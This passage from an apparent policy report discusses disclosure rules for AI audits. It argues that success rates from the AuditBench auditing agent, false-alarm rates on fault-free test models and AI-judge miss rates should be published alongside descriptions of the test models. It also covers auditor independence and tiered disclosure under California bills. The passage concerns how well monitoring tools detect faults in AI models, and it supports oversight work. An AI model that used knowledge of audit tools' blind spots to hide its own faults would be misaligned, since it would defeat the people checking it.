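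A disclosure rule that required only a success rate could mislead people. The agent in *AuditBench* succeeded more than twice as often on the easiest group of models as on the hardest. Two auditors using it could therefore truthfully publish very different rates, and a customer would wrongly conclude that one had a much better tool. The rule would also have to require a description of the test models. Strong audits are clear about the thresholds they used and the limits of their data, as Diakopoulos notes, and the same applies to tests of auditing tools.

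A disclosure rule would also cost small auditors more, relative to their size, than large ones. Few small auditors could build 59 fault-free models to measure false alarms. A clearinghouse or a public institute could build one private set of test models and let every auditor use it. This would make the published error rates comparable.

### Where the proposals already agree

There is broad agreement that auditors should be independent and deal openly with conflicts of interest. SB 813, AB 1405, the evaluators' letter, the November recommendations and the clearinghouse proposal all address this. SB 813 prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result, and OpenAI says its contracts already follow that rule.

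Several texts also allow a simple form of tiered disclosure, in which regulators may see more than the public. EU rules give the AI Office a fuller report than everyone else gets, and California's November recommendations would give regulators unredacted findings. California's SB 53 and SB 813 both require an explanation of redactions, which gives other states a legal model they could copy.

The clearinghouse proposal recommends that audited companies not choose their own auditors. California's experts suggest only that the state consider this.

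The largest gap in disclosure is error rates, and California could fill it without another law. AB 1405 lets the Government Operations Agency adopt regulations and set further professional standards for registered auditors, including on competence. The agency could require every registered auditor that relies on an AI judge to publish how often the judge misses faults and how often it raises false alarms.
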